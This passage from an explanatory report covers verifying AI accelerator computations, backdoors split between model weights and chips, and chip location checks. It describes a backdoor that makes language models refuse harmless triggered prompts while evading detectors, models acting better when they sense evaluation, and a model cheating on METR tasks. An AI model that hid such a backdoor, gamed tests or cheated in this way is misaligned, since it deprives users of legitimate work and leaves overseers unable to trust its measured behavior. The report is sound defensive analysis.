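| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | No |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | No |

A wrong product never passes more than half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives a short proof. Let *D = AB − C* be the matrix of errors, and suppose the entry in row *i* and column *j* isn't zero. The product passes only if every row of *Dr* is zero. Row *i* is:

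*(Dr)ᵢ = (terms that don't involve rⱼ) + Dᵢⱼrⱼ*

Changing *rⱼ* from 0 to 1 changes this sum by *Dᵢⱼ*, so the sum can't be zero in both cases, and at least one of the two equally likely values exposes the error. If each round uses a new *r*, a wrong product passes *k* rounds with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ, which is about one in a thousand for 10 rounds and one in a million for 20.

Each round takes about 3*n*² operations, compared with *n*³ for the full multiplication. For *n* = 4,096, that is about 1,365 times fewer.

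The check saves less time than it saves operations. Veit (2026), in *Kernel Contracts*, ran 10 rounds of it on an NVIDIA H100. For *n* = 4,096, the check needed 0.7% as many operations as the multiplication but took 8.1% as long, because multiplying by a few narrow columns leaves much of a GPU idle. For *n* = 32,768, it took 0.48% as long, or 2.69% with a 16-bit format common in AI. In these tests, each chip checked its own work. That can catch a random fault, but a trojan might corrupt the check as well, so a verifier who distrusts the chip should run the check elsewhere.

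The verifier must also choose *r* after the chip has returned *C*, and needs access to *A* and *B*. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) notes that a cryptographic commitment to secret weights, which fixes them without revealing them, is not enough by itself. *Maverick* (2026) points out that the test saves no computation when the chip multiplies a matrix by a single column of numbers, as it does when a language model writes one user's reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A verifier with the finished reply can process all its tokens together, which makes the test useful again.

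### Why honest chips disagree

The guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, but AI chips mostly use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. Each addition may round the result, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total.

Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) show in *Hawkeye* that the order of addition can change the result with 16-bit numbers. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 and then 1 gives 1. But if the chip adds −65,504 and 1 first, it has to round −65,503 to −65,504, and the total is 0. They also found a sum of four products whose correct value is 0.002. It comes to 0 on one NVIDIA GPU, the L40S, and to 0.0020 on another, the A100.

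The order can change even on a single GPU. A GPU usually handles several requests in one batch, and the batch size affects which routine the software uses for the multiplication. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times through a large Qwen model. The model produced 80 different replies, even though it always picked its highest-scoring token and so had no deliberate randomness.

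A verifier who chooses a very different chip to avoid a shared trojan may get more false alarms. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared accelerators from five vendors on variants of about 4,000 real models. By Veit's account of the results, the share of models whose output differed from an NVIDIA H200's was 0.2% on AMD's chip, 0.4% on Intel's, 5.1% on Huawei's and 14.1% on Apple's.

A mismatch also doesn't prove that either chip is faulty. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) describes cases in which a model classifies the same input differently depending only on the hardware it runs on.

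### What a tolerance can hide

The usual solution is to accept small differences, but this also lets small amounts of tampering go undetected. Veit changed one number in a matrix product and ran Freivalds' test with a tolerance. The test missed every change of up to half the tolerance and caught every change of at least one and a half times the tolerance.

*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) likewise treats anything within its error budget as noise. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) recommends at least 32-bit precision for checking a model's answers, because its researchers found that an attacker could exploit the tolerance. They add that calculating a change that would exploit it usually takes longer than a user would wait for a reply, but regard this as a practical obstacle and not a guarantee.

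Badash and colleagues object that nobody has shown such tolerances are secure against a deliberate attacker. This matters most for subtle tampering. A trojan that adds 10 to a category's score would far exceed any sensible tolerance, but a much smaller change could fall within it and still change the answer when two categories are nearly tied.

### Checking a language model's replies

Two methods check language models despite rounding differences. Both have the verifier rerun the model on the prompt and the finished reply.

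*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the company running the model save a fingerprint of its internal values. For every 32 tokens, the company stores the 128 largest values from the last layer in 258 bytes, because large values are less sensitive to rounding. The verifier recomputes these values and counts how many differ substantially.

The researchers tested three models on A100s and on consumer RTX 4090s, sometimes using one type of GPU to write the reply and the other to check it. Every honest reply passed, and every reply from a different model, an altered prompt or a lower precision than promised failed. Honest runs had at most 28 substantial mismatches out of 128, runs with altered prompts had at least 67, and the limit was 38. They set the limits using some of the same measurements, so the perfect score is weaker evidence that the check would work on other hardware.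 They also expect slight retraining to be much harder to detect.

The fingerprint has another gap. It shows that the promised model processed the text, but a cheaper model could have written it.

Karvonen and colleagues address this by checking the choice of each token. Software normally adds a random number to every possible token's score and picks the highest total. If the company and the verifier start from the same random seed, they add the same numbers, and more than 98% of their tokens match. When they choose different tokens, the method measures the gap between the verifier's totals for the two:

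*δ = z(verifier's token) − z(company's token)*

A small gap is probably due to rounding, so the verifier averages the gaps over many tokens. The researchers measured accuracy on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect), with false alarms limited to 1%. After 300 tokens, the method scored above 0.999 at detecting a model whose weights had been rounded to 4 bits. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. A second version, which compares compressed internal values, needed two tokens to detect the 4-bit model.

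Both versions worked less well across different kinds of GPU. The second version needed 0.28 bytes of fingerprint per token to detect one subtle change in a 30-billion-weight Qwen model with a score of 0.999 when both sides used H200s. When the company used an A100, it needed 7.25 bytes, about 26 times as much. When the honest group included several kinds of GPU, the first version with simple averaging couldn't reliably detect the two smallest changes in this model.

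Neither team tested a trojan. Most of the changes they made affected every reply a little, so the evidence built up over many tokens. A trojan with a rare trigger would change almost none of the replies. If it made a model refuse a harmless question, the refusal would probably differ from the rerun by far more than rounding could explain, but only a verifier who reran that reply would notice.

### Reproducing a GPU exactly

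A verifier that could reproduce a GPU's rounding exactly would not need a tolerance. Badash and colleagues worked out the order of additions and the rounding rules inside NVIDIA's tensor cores by running specially chosen multiplications. Their software then reproduced 4,096-by-4,096 matrix products on an ordinary processor, matching every bit. They tested three generations of GPU and three number formats.

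Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, extended this to the other steps in a language model. The software matched every value it checked in one type of layer of a small Qwen model on four types of NVIDIA GPU. It also matched all 71 million values in a test of the more complicated attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones. To repeat a calculation exactly, the verifier needs to know:

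- the type of GPU;
- the exact weights;
- how the company divided the model among GPUs;
- the software versions;
- the batch size at each step.

Only the last of these normally changes from moment to moment. The method doesn't work with routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive, though Cankaya found these only in some models with compressed weights. The software also doesn't yet cover training, other vendors' chips or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include most frontier models.

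Software that exactly reproduces a GPU's results on an ordinary processor largely removes the conflict between using different hardware and getting matching results. An ordinary processor shares little of a GPU's circuitry, so it is unlikely to contain the same trojan. But researchers build this software by measuring real GPUs. If those GPUs had an alteration that was always active, the software might copy it as normal behavior.

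The computing required seems manageable. In Cankaya's main example, the verifier rechecks 3,200 replies a day from a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. This would take about three server processors, or at least 30 with a tenfold allowance for the extra work of imitating the GPU. The paper estimates that "tens to hundreds" of processors are needed, but its highest figure, 275, leaves out that allowance and would rise to at least 2,750 with it.

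### Cryptographic proofs

A company that doesn't want to give a verifier its weights can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing them. A chip that miscalculated would have only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof of the wrong answer.

Proving a calculation this way is slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 986 seconds to commit to the calculation and 803 seconds to prove it, for one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. If every token needed both steps, a 2,000-token reply would take about 41 days.

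Newer systems make proofs less work by proving less. *IMMACULATE* (2026) requires proofs only for randomly chosen requests, and instead of the exact calculation, the company proves a statistic that tolerates rounding. *Seal, Then Sample*, which covers models from GPT-2 to one with 70 billion weights, can prove a random selection of the steps in a calculation. Both could miss a rare error that falls outside the selection.

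### Chips that miscalculate silently

**Silent data corruption** is a wrong result that faulty hardware produces without signaling an error. It is common enough that a verifier who checks many results should expect to find some.

*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 1,000 per million chips in Google's data centers cause silent data corruption, with rates from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 computing platforms. Meta (2025) also reports about one silent fault per thousand devices, and SIGARCH, an association of computer architects, gives a similar rate for processors at Meta, Google and Alibaba. At one in a thousand, a fleet of 100,000 accelerators would have 100 faulty chips.

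A faulty chip usually gives correct results. In Google's tests, AI accelerators known to be defective gave a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 1,100 hours. Large training runs use so many chips that errors still occur regularly. Veit cites six interruptions from silent data corruption during a 54-day period when Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100s. According to the web page *Silent data corruption*, Google has reported such events "every week or two".

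Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated permanent faults in the circuits of a data center GPU. Only 1.01% of the silent errors produced infinity or the special value "not a number", which software can easily detect. The rest produced ordinary but incorrect numbers.

An operator who finds a wrong answer will usually, and reasonably, suspect a defect, so a trojan could escape investigation. Google sends fewer than 10% of its detected defective chips back to the vendor for detailed analysis, and in 36% of those cases the vendor can't reproduce the problem. If the vendor is responsible for the trojan, sending it the chip is unlikely to help.

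Repeating the calculation on several chips can narrow down the cause:

| Result of the repeat | Likely explanations |
|---|---|
| Only the original chip is wrong | A defect in that chip, or tampering with it alone |
| Every chip of that model is wrong in the same way, and other designs disagree with them | A design bug, a software bug or a trojan in the design |
| The original chip now gives the right answer | An intermittent fault, or a trojan whose trigger didn't recur |

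The last result is the hardest to interpret. Meta explains that silent faults depend on the data and on the device's voltage, temperature and age, so an accidental fault may not recur. A trojan that counts inputs, like the one in FINN-Tro, might not act on the same image twice either.

Operators already use recomputation to catch defects. Meta describes repeating randomly chosen training steps on spare machines and halting training if the results differ. It acknowledges that this requires major changes to the training software and extra infrastructure. The same routine could expose a trojan if the spare machines used a different chip design, but training would then have to tolerate more rounding differences.

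### What recomputation misses

A trojan can leak weights or prompts while leaving every answer correct. Recomputing the answers would not reveal the leak, so a data center still needs shielding and limits on outgoing data.

Cankaya found that different cards of the same GPU model gave identical results, even when they came from different cloud companies. Identical results make comparison simple, but both cards would also contain any trojan in the design. Chips from different companies are a better choice, although they may share an IP core or a foundry. A wrong result would pass the check only if both chips made the same mistake on the same input, which is much harder to arrange than a trojan in one of them. The verifier should also avoid running the same tampered software on both machines.

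Rechecking a random sample of replies is almost useless against a trojan that acts once, on a single customer's prompt. The formula for sampling physical chips also applies to replies. Rechecking 3,200 of them gives a 96% chance of finding at least one wrong reply if one in a thousand is wrong, but only a 0.3% chance if one in a million is. Raising the second figure to 95% would take about three million checks.

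The operator would have to recheck every reply to catch such a trojan. Karvonen and colleagues note that a GPU often processes a finished text three to five times as fast as it writes one. Checking every reply might therefore take a fifth to a third as much computing as writing them. That is a lot of extra computing for a large service, but it may be practical for a few important decisions.

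## What a compromised chip would do to model evaluations

AI companies judge a model's safety mainly through evaluations, which test what it can do and how it behaves, rather than by rechecking its replies on other hardware. These evaluations also run on accelerators, so a compromised chip could affect the results.

### The argument behind an evaluation

An evaluation might put 10,000 harmful requests to a model and count how many it refuses. If it refuses them all, the evaluator would like to conclude that it will refuse such requests in use. That conclusion depends on five assumptions:

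1. The company will deploy the same weights that the evaluator tested.
2. The test machine used those weights and did the arithmetic correctly.
3. The scores and logs accurately record what the model did.
4. The test inputs resemble the inputs the model will receive in use.
5. The machines that serve customers will compute the same answers as the test machine.

Compromised hardware could make any of these false except the first.

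| Assumption | What could go wrong | Closest published result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct weights and arithmetic | The chip calculates with different weights from those in the file | The traffic-sign trojan, which replaced 30 weights inside the chip |
| Accurate records | Something changes a score or log before anyone reads it | Rowhammer attacks that took control of the host, where software keeps such records |
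| Representative tests | The chip acts on a trigger that no test includes | Split backdoors in language models |
| Same behavior in use | The test machine is clean, but the deployment machines are not | Split backdoors, which do almost nothing on a clean chip |

A trojan in an accelerator can't normally edit a log file, because the host computer writes it. But evaluators often use a second AI model to grade the replies. Amgain and colleagues, for example, used one language model to judge whether another's remarks were negative. If the grading model also runs on compromised accelerators, a trojan could alter its verdicts too.

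### What the usual checks rule out

Comparing a model file's hash with the published one rules out a corrupted download or an edited file. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a stronger check. The evaluator would run the tests in a trusted execution environment, which would publish the results with hashes of the weights and the test code. Customers could later confirm that their replies came from the audited model. This would make it much harder for a company to test one model and sell another, but it would miss a later change in memory, as in the Eclypsium demonstration, or a swap inside the chip.

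*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes early work on using zero-knowledge proofs to confirm that the weights in use match the audited ones. The proofs would also catch a chip's miscalculations, but they are still too slow for routine use with large models.

Testing the model's behavior rules out failures that happen often on the test machine, whatever their cause. It would easily catch a trojan that had already reduced a classifier's accuracy to 10%. But a test covers only one combination of model and machine. As Amgain and colleagues point out, a model that seems harmless on trusted hardware may still misbehave on the accelerator it was prepared for.

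Researchers can also examine a model's **activations**, the intermediate values it computes between input and output. The detector WeightWatch, for example, flags inputs whose activations shift unusually far in the directions affected by a change to the weights. Amgain and colleagues tested it on three language models without the hardware trojan. When the whole backdoor was in the weights, WeightWatch flagged every prompt that contained the trigger. When the backdoor was split between model and chip, it flagged only 3% to 14% of those prompts, about its false-alarm rate.

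This kind of examination can therefore rule out some backdoors that are entirely in the weights. It can't reveal hardware interference when researchers run it on a clean machine, because there is none to observe. On a suspect machine, they can read the activations only through the hardware they distrust, and a compromised component could alter the values when the chip computes them, stores them or sends them to the host. None of the accelerator trojans described earlier disguised its effects in this way, so careful measurements on the tampered chip might have exposed them.

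### What 10,000 clean tests show

Suppose a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n*

If 10,000 tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. If the true rate were higher than that, at least 95% of such test runs would have included a failure. Within this bound, a service with a million requests a day could still have up to about 300 failures a day.

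The bound also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. An attacker's trigger is not. Let *q* be the share of requests in use that contain the trigger, *a* the failure rate on those requests and *b* the failure rate on all others. The overall failure rate is:

*p(use) = qa + (1 − q)b*

If none of the tests contains the trigger, they provide an estimate of *b* but no information about *a*, which could be close to 100%. The attacker also has some control over *q* because they decide when to send the trigger, and they can include it in their first prompt. If the trigger would appear by chance in one prompt in a trillion, 10,000 tests have a one-in-100-million chance of including it, and a million tests have a one-in-a-million chance.

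The number of machines matters too. If an evaluator runs all 10,000 tests on eight accelerators, they learn a lot about the model's ordinary behavior but have sampled only eight chips. Suppose those eight are a random sample of the company's chips and an altered chip would always reveal itself. Even then, eight clean results would show with 95% confidence only that no more than about 31% of the chips are altered. (This figure uses the exact formula, because 3/*n* is a poor approximation when *n* is small.)

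### Faults that evaluations missed

A model can pass its tests and still perform badly on some machines, and this has happened by accident. Anthropic runs its model, Claude, on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA GPUs and Google TPUs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs that made some of Claude's replies worse in August and September 2025.

One bug sent some requests to the wrong servers, affecting 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another, on TPU servers, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts. The third was in a compiler, the software that translates a model's code into instructions for the chip. It could make the TPUs drop the most probable next token, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations.

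Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and small trial deployments. These didn't catch the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users noticed it first, but their complaints were hard to distinguish from ordinary feedback. The routing bug began on August 5, and Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late August.

The compiler bug also appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were switched on, so software that reads a model's activations might also make a fault disappear. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors, which supports repeating tests on different hardware.

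All three were accidental software faults, and they were common enough for many users to complain. A trojan that acted only on one customer's prompt would be much harder to notice this way.

### Backdoors in the weights

An attacker who wants a model to respond to a secret trigger can put a backdoor in the weights, either by adding examples to the training data or by editing the weights file after training. This is usually a more pressing concern for evaluators than a compromised chip, because the attacker doesn't need access to the chip's design, its manufacture or the server.

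Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger for a backdoor in either the chip or the model's weights, but the two kinds of backdoor call for different checks. A backdoor in the weights is present in every copy of the model, so researchers can search for it on hardware they trust. Repeating a test on a second chip wouldn't expose it, because both chips would give the same bad answer.

A scan of the weights can miss a hardware trojan completely, but a second, clean chip would give a different answer if the test happened to include the trigger. Amgain and colleagues compared their split backdoor with BadEdit, an existing method that puts everything in the weights. BadEdit made the Qwen2.5 model refuse 97% of harmless prompts that contained the trigger, on any hardware. The split backdoor did the same only on hardware with the trojan.

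### How much should evaluators worry?

One reason for doubt is that AI companies often replace their models. An attacker would have to adapt the attack to each new model, either by programming the trojan after delivery, as Warnecke and colleagues proposed, or by editing the model before it runs on the chip.

Small updates may not be enough to stop a split backdoor. Amgain and colleagues applied CROW, a method that retrains a model to remove backdoors, and their attack still succeeded 84% to 96% of the time. But CROW adjusts an existing model. If a company switches to a new one, the attacker's edits are gone, and someone has to make them again for the backdoor to work.

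A trojan also has to recognize its target or receive information about it, which is why the traffic-sign attack required access to the device after delivery and the split attacks required an edited model. Each extra step is another chance for the attack to be discovered, and someone with that much access to an AI company's servers would usually have easier ways to do harm.

The trojan only has to stay inactive until its trigger appears, so it doesn't need to recognize an evaluation. A model that deliberately behaves better during tests has a harder task, because it has to distinguish them from ordinary use, an ability called evaluation awareness. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness as one of three main limitations of testing only a finished model.

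Another reason for caution is that, until recently, the published demonstrations involved only small image classifiers. The language-model attack weakens this concern because it worked on models with billions of weights, but those tests didn't use a tampered accelerator.

Together, these objections make a targeted trojan an unlikely explanation for a misleading evaluation of a frontier model. They are weaker for a custom accelerator whose supplier also prepares the model. They also don't apply in the same way to attacks through memory, drivers or firmware, because an attacker can adapt those attacks to whatever model is running.

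### What outside evaluators examine

Public accounts of outside evaluations include little information about whether the chips are sound. In June, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, which lets outside software send requests to the company's model. METR's report (2026) doesn't mention hardware.

The model's cheating was a more immediate problem for METR's measurements. METR estimates the length of software task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate for this model was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, but more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

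Two agreements announced in autumn 2026 give outsiders more access. One, announced in October in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), gives a team from METR employee-like access. Its stated aim is for evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does. That would help if Anthropic knew about a problem with its chips and hadn't disclosed it, but much less if Anthropic didn't know about the problem either.

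In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The list he quotes from OpenAI of what assessors may see includes model checkpoints (saved versions of the weights), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documentation, but not the integrity of the accelerators.

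It isn't among the assessors' stated topics either:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will study whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them, and whether anyone could detect this from the models' reasoning.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and test its monitoring.
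- **Transluce** will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
- **Goodfire** will analyze the inner workings of models to help monitor and correct their training.

The section on "attestation" in OpenAI's announcement uses the word to mean OpenAI's formal confirmation of information from conversations with employees, not a chip's signed report. Apollo Research can't publish such information unless OpenAI confirms it this way or Apollo can establish it independently.

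The lack of published results doesn't show that the companies' hardware goes unchecked, because their security teams may check it privately. But outside evaluators who don't examine the chips have to trust them, and so do readers of the evaluators' reports.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors examine a company's models and systems, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. Its main concerns about hardware are that someone with access to the hardware could steal or tamper with a model, and that unexplained computing could indicate an undisclosed training run. These concerns are separate from whether a chip does its arithmetic correctly.

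The same paper defines four levels of assurance. The lowest, described as the best of current practice, typically involves a few weeks of testing through an API and limited private information. The top two levels aren't feasible yet. The highest would rule out serious deception by the company under audit, but a chip supplier could still have deceived that company.

### Practical precautions

Evaluators can run tests on the machines that serve customers. Anthropic decided to do this continuously after the 2025 bugs. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit may examine a trial setup that differs from the one in use. Sending test prompts through the ordinary service at different times would reach more of the company's accelerators. The tests would still probably not contain a secret trigger, but they could reveal a group of chips that behaves differently from the rest.

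Repeating the most important tests on a different family of chips would also help. A company that already uses GPUs and TPUs has the equipment to do this. Evaluators should compare individual replies as well as overall scores, because a trojan that changed one reply in 10,000 would move the score by at most 0.01 percentage points, too little for anyone to notice. The rechecking methods in the previous section can help distinguish a trojan's change from ordinary rounding differences. The cost should be manageable because an evaluation, unlike a busy service, has a fixed set of prompts.

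Evaluators should also record the hardware and firmware they used. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and expire when those assumptions no longer hold. The record could include the type and number of accelerators and the firmware, driver and compiler versions. If someone later discovered a compromised chip design or firmware version, the company would know which evaluations to repeat.

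## Verifying rules on computing power with chips that may lie

Some rules on AI apply to computing power instead of models. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of accelerators, which are harder to hide or copy than software, so a government might restrict who can own them or what owners can do with them. A verifier then has to check whether the party bound by the rule, called the prover, is following it. The verifier may want to know where the chips are and how much and what kind of computation they do.

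The amount of computation in a training run is:

*operations = chips × peak speed × average share of peak × time*

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed, it does about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 32,000 of these chips. If altered firmware reported 20% of peak speed instead of 40%, the run would look half as large.

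The total doesn't show what the chips were doing, because an accelerator can train a new model one day and run an existing one for customers the next. Verifying a rule that limits training but not ordinary use also requires evidence about the type of work.

### Smugglers and rival states

Export enforcement is the simpler problem, and regulators mostly need to know where a chip is. For example, the United States may want to know whether a chip sold to a company in Malaysia has ended up in China. An American company designed the chip and US regulators can give that company orders, so the main suspect is whoever owned the chip after the sale.

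An agreement between rival states is much harder to check. If the United States and China agreed to limit training, each country's inspectors would need evidence about data centers in the other. NVIDIA designed many of the chips in American data centers, and some Chinese data centers are full of Huawei chips, so each government would be relying on hardware from a company in the other's country. Both would also want to keep their weights, training data and military work secret.

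### How signal delay limits distance

The leading method for checking a chip's location uses landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known places. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how it works. A landmark sends the chip a message, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the landmark measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after time *t*, the chip's distance *d* is limited by:

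*d ≤ ct/2*

Here *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometers a second, and the division by two accounts for the round trip. A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. All of mainland China is farther than that from Kuala Lumpur, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server there would show that the chip wasn't on the mainland. It wouldn't show that the chip was in Malaysia, because Singapore and much of the rest of Southeast Asia are also within range.

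Real networks are slower than this limit. Light travels at about two-thirds of its full speed in optical fiber, cables rarely run straight, and every piece of network equipment adds a delay. If the chip takes 5 milliseconds to sign its reply, that alone adds 750 kilometers to the bound. These delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is. A slow reply therefore proves little, since the chip may have been smuggled or the network may just be busy.

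Using several landmarks narrows the area where the chip could be, because it has to be within range of all of them. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal, concedes that the method is much less precise than GPS but argues that it is harder to fool. GPS signals are also too weak to get through the walls of a data center.

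Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best. An unexplained delay of 0.2 milliseconds adds 30 kilometers, or almost 20 miles, to the estimated distance. That is precise enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not one data center from another nearby.

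### What the bound assumes about the key

The delay before a reply arrives sets a maximum distance to the device that signed it. The verifier assumes that device is the chip, because only the chip should have its secret key. If a smuggler copied the key to an ordinary computer in Malaysia, that computer could answer the checks while the chip was being used in China.

Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a GPU might be able to extract its key. Researchers have already extracted attestation keys from Intel and AMD server processors. NVIDIA gives every chip a different key, so a smuggler would have to repeat the work for each chip. A trojan in the chip's root of trust, or a thief at the site where the keys are installed, could expose many keys at once.

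Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by a hardware fingerprint based on that chip's physical characteristics instead of a stored key. Their prototype recognized GPUs it had seen before with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. A real system would have to distinguish hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model. The verifier would also need to record each fingerprint before anyone could tamper with the chip.

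Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another approach, in which chips regularly confirm that they are still next to the same neighbors. This would reveal that a few chips had left a cluster, but not where the cluster is, so a smuggler could move all the chips together without being detected.

### CSET's assessment

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), the most thorough review of these methods, compares them on how well the results can be verified, their accuracy, their security and how easily a regulator can repeat them. It favors a central system of signal-delay checks, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. Inspections alone would cost more as the number of chips grew, and the report considers video inspections, inventory software and mailing chips in for examination less robust.

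CSET concludes that the system would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and would help enforcement by producing leads for investigators and making smuggling more expensive. But CSET also finds significant shortcomings that it says have received too little attention. Its assessment is more cautious than that of IAPS, which estimated that its own proposal would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

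CSET recommends that an independent organization, certified by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), operate the landmarks and the servers that collect results. It also recommends that a single body keep track of where each chip is supposed to be, even after several changes of owner. Companies should be able to try different methods, according to CSET, before BIS decides whether to require a particular one.

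NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software already does part of this job. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States, which are cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs, to use the software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 data center GPUs and that NVIDIA will also keep inspecting customers' sites. The software estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026).

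This weakens the claim in Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that tracking chips in real time isn't feasible at scale, but it doesn't show that the tool would catch a determined smuggler. The cloud company that runs the software may be the party under suspicion, and a well-resourced adversary might be able to make a chip appear to be in a permitted location. The tool's attestation reportedly works only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, although the H100 can also sign reports. NVIDIA hasn't said when the requirement starts or which chips it covers.

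Tech Policy Press makes the stronger point that location checks can't show who is using a chip. The same GPU in Singapore might serve an American company or train a model for a customer with ties to China. The Commerce Department issued rules on remote access in November 2026 to deal with this problem.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require some form of checking for exported AI chips, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions, under which exported chips would need a "chip security mechanism" that could reliably show, as far as practicable, whether someone had illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, so signal-delay checks would qualify, as would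 periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site.

The committee's version also gives the government more time than the original:

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Require a security mechanism on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Require reports of failed checks and signs of tampering | 180 days | One year |
| Finish an assessment of stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years |
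| Require stronger mechanisms that the assessment supports | Mandatory | Optional, within two years of the assessment |

Stronger mechanisms might therefore not become compulsory until about four years after enactment, if at all. Rehman also objects to the word "periodic". If the owner knows when the inspectors are coming, it can move incriminating equipment beforehand, so inspections should be random or at very short notice.

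The reporting rule has a similar weakness when the chip can't be trusted. BIS would learn about a chip that stopped replying, because the check would fail, but not about a copied key that let the wrong machine give the right reply.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But NVIDIA's engineers apparently disagreed in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes an interview that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, gave to *MIT Technology Review*. Foster said NVIDIA's representatives had reacted to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to the magazine's request for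 comment.

Foster's account fits with what NVIDIA has said publicly. AI Frontiers reports that the company has acknowledged it could build a system to transmit limited data about a chip's location and configuration. The article also quotes a former Intel firmware engineer who thinks a firmware update would be enough. But the industry's objection has some basis, because it is harder to make a location check that resists an owner who controls the chip than to simply add one. CSET's reservations are mostly about making the check resistant.

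Supporters have tried to pass the bill as part of the annual National Defense Authorization Act. Chow (2026) reported the move in July, along with China's opposition, in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The bill was one of three chip measures under discussion. The other two were the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict chipmaking equipment. In November, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported that a controversy over NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had made these measures more likely to pass.

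On December 3, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the three bills. His was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). At a hearing the same day, Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips into China.

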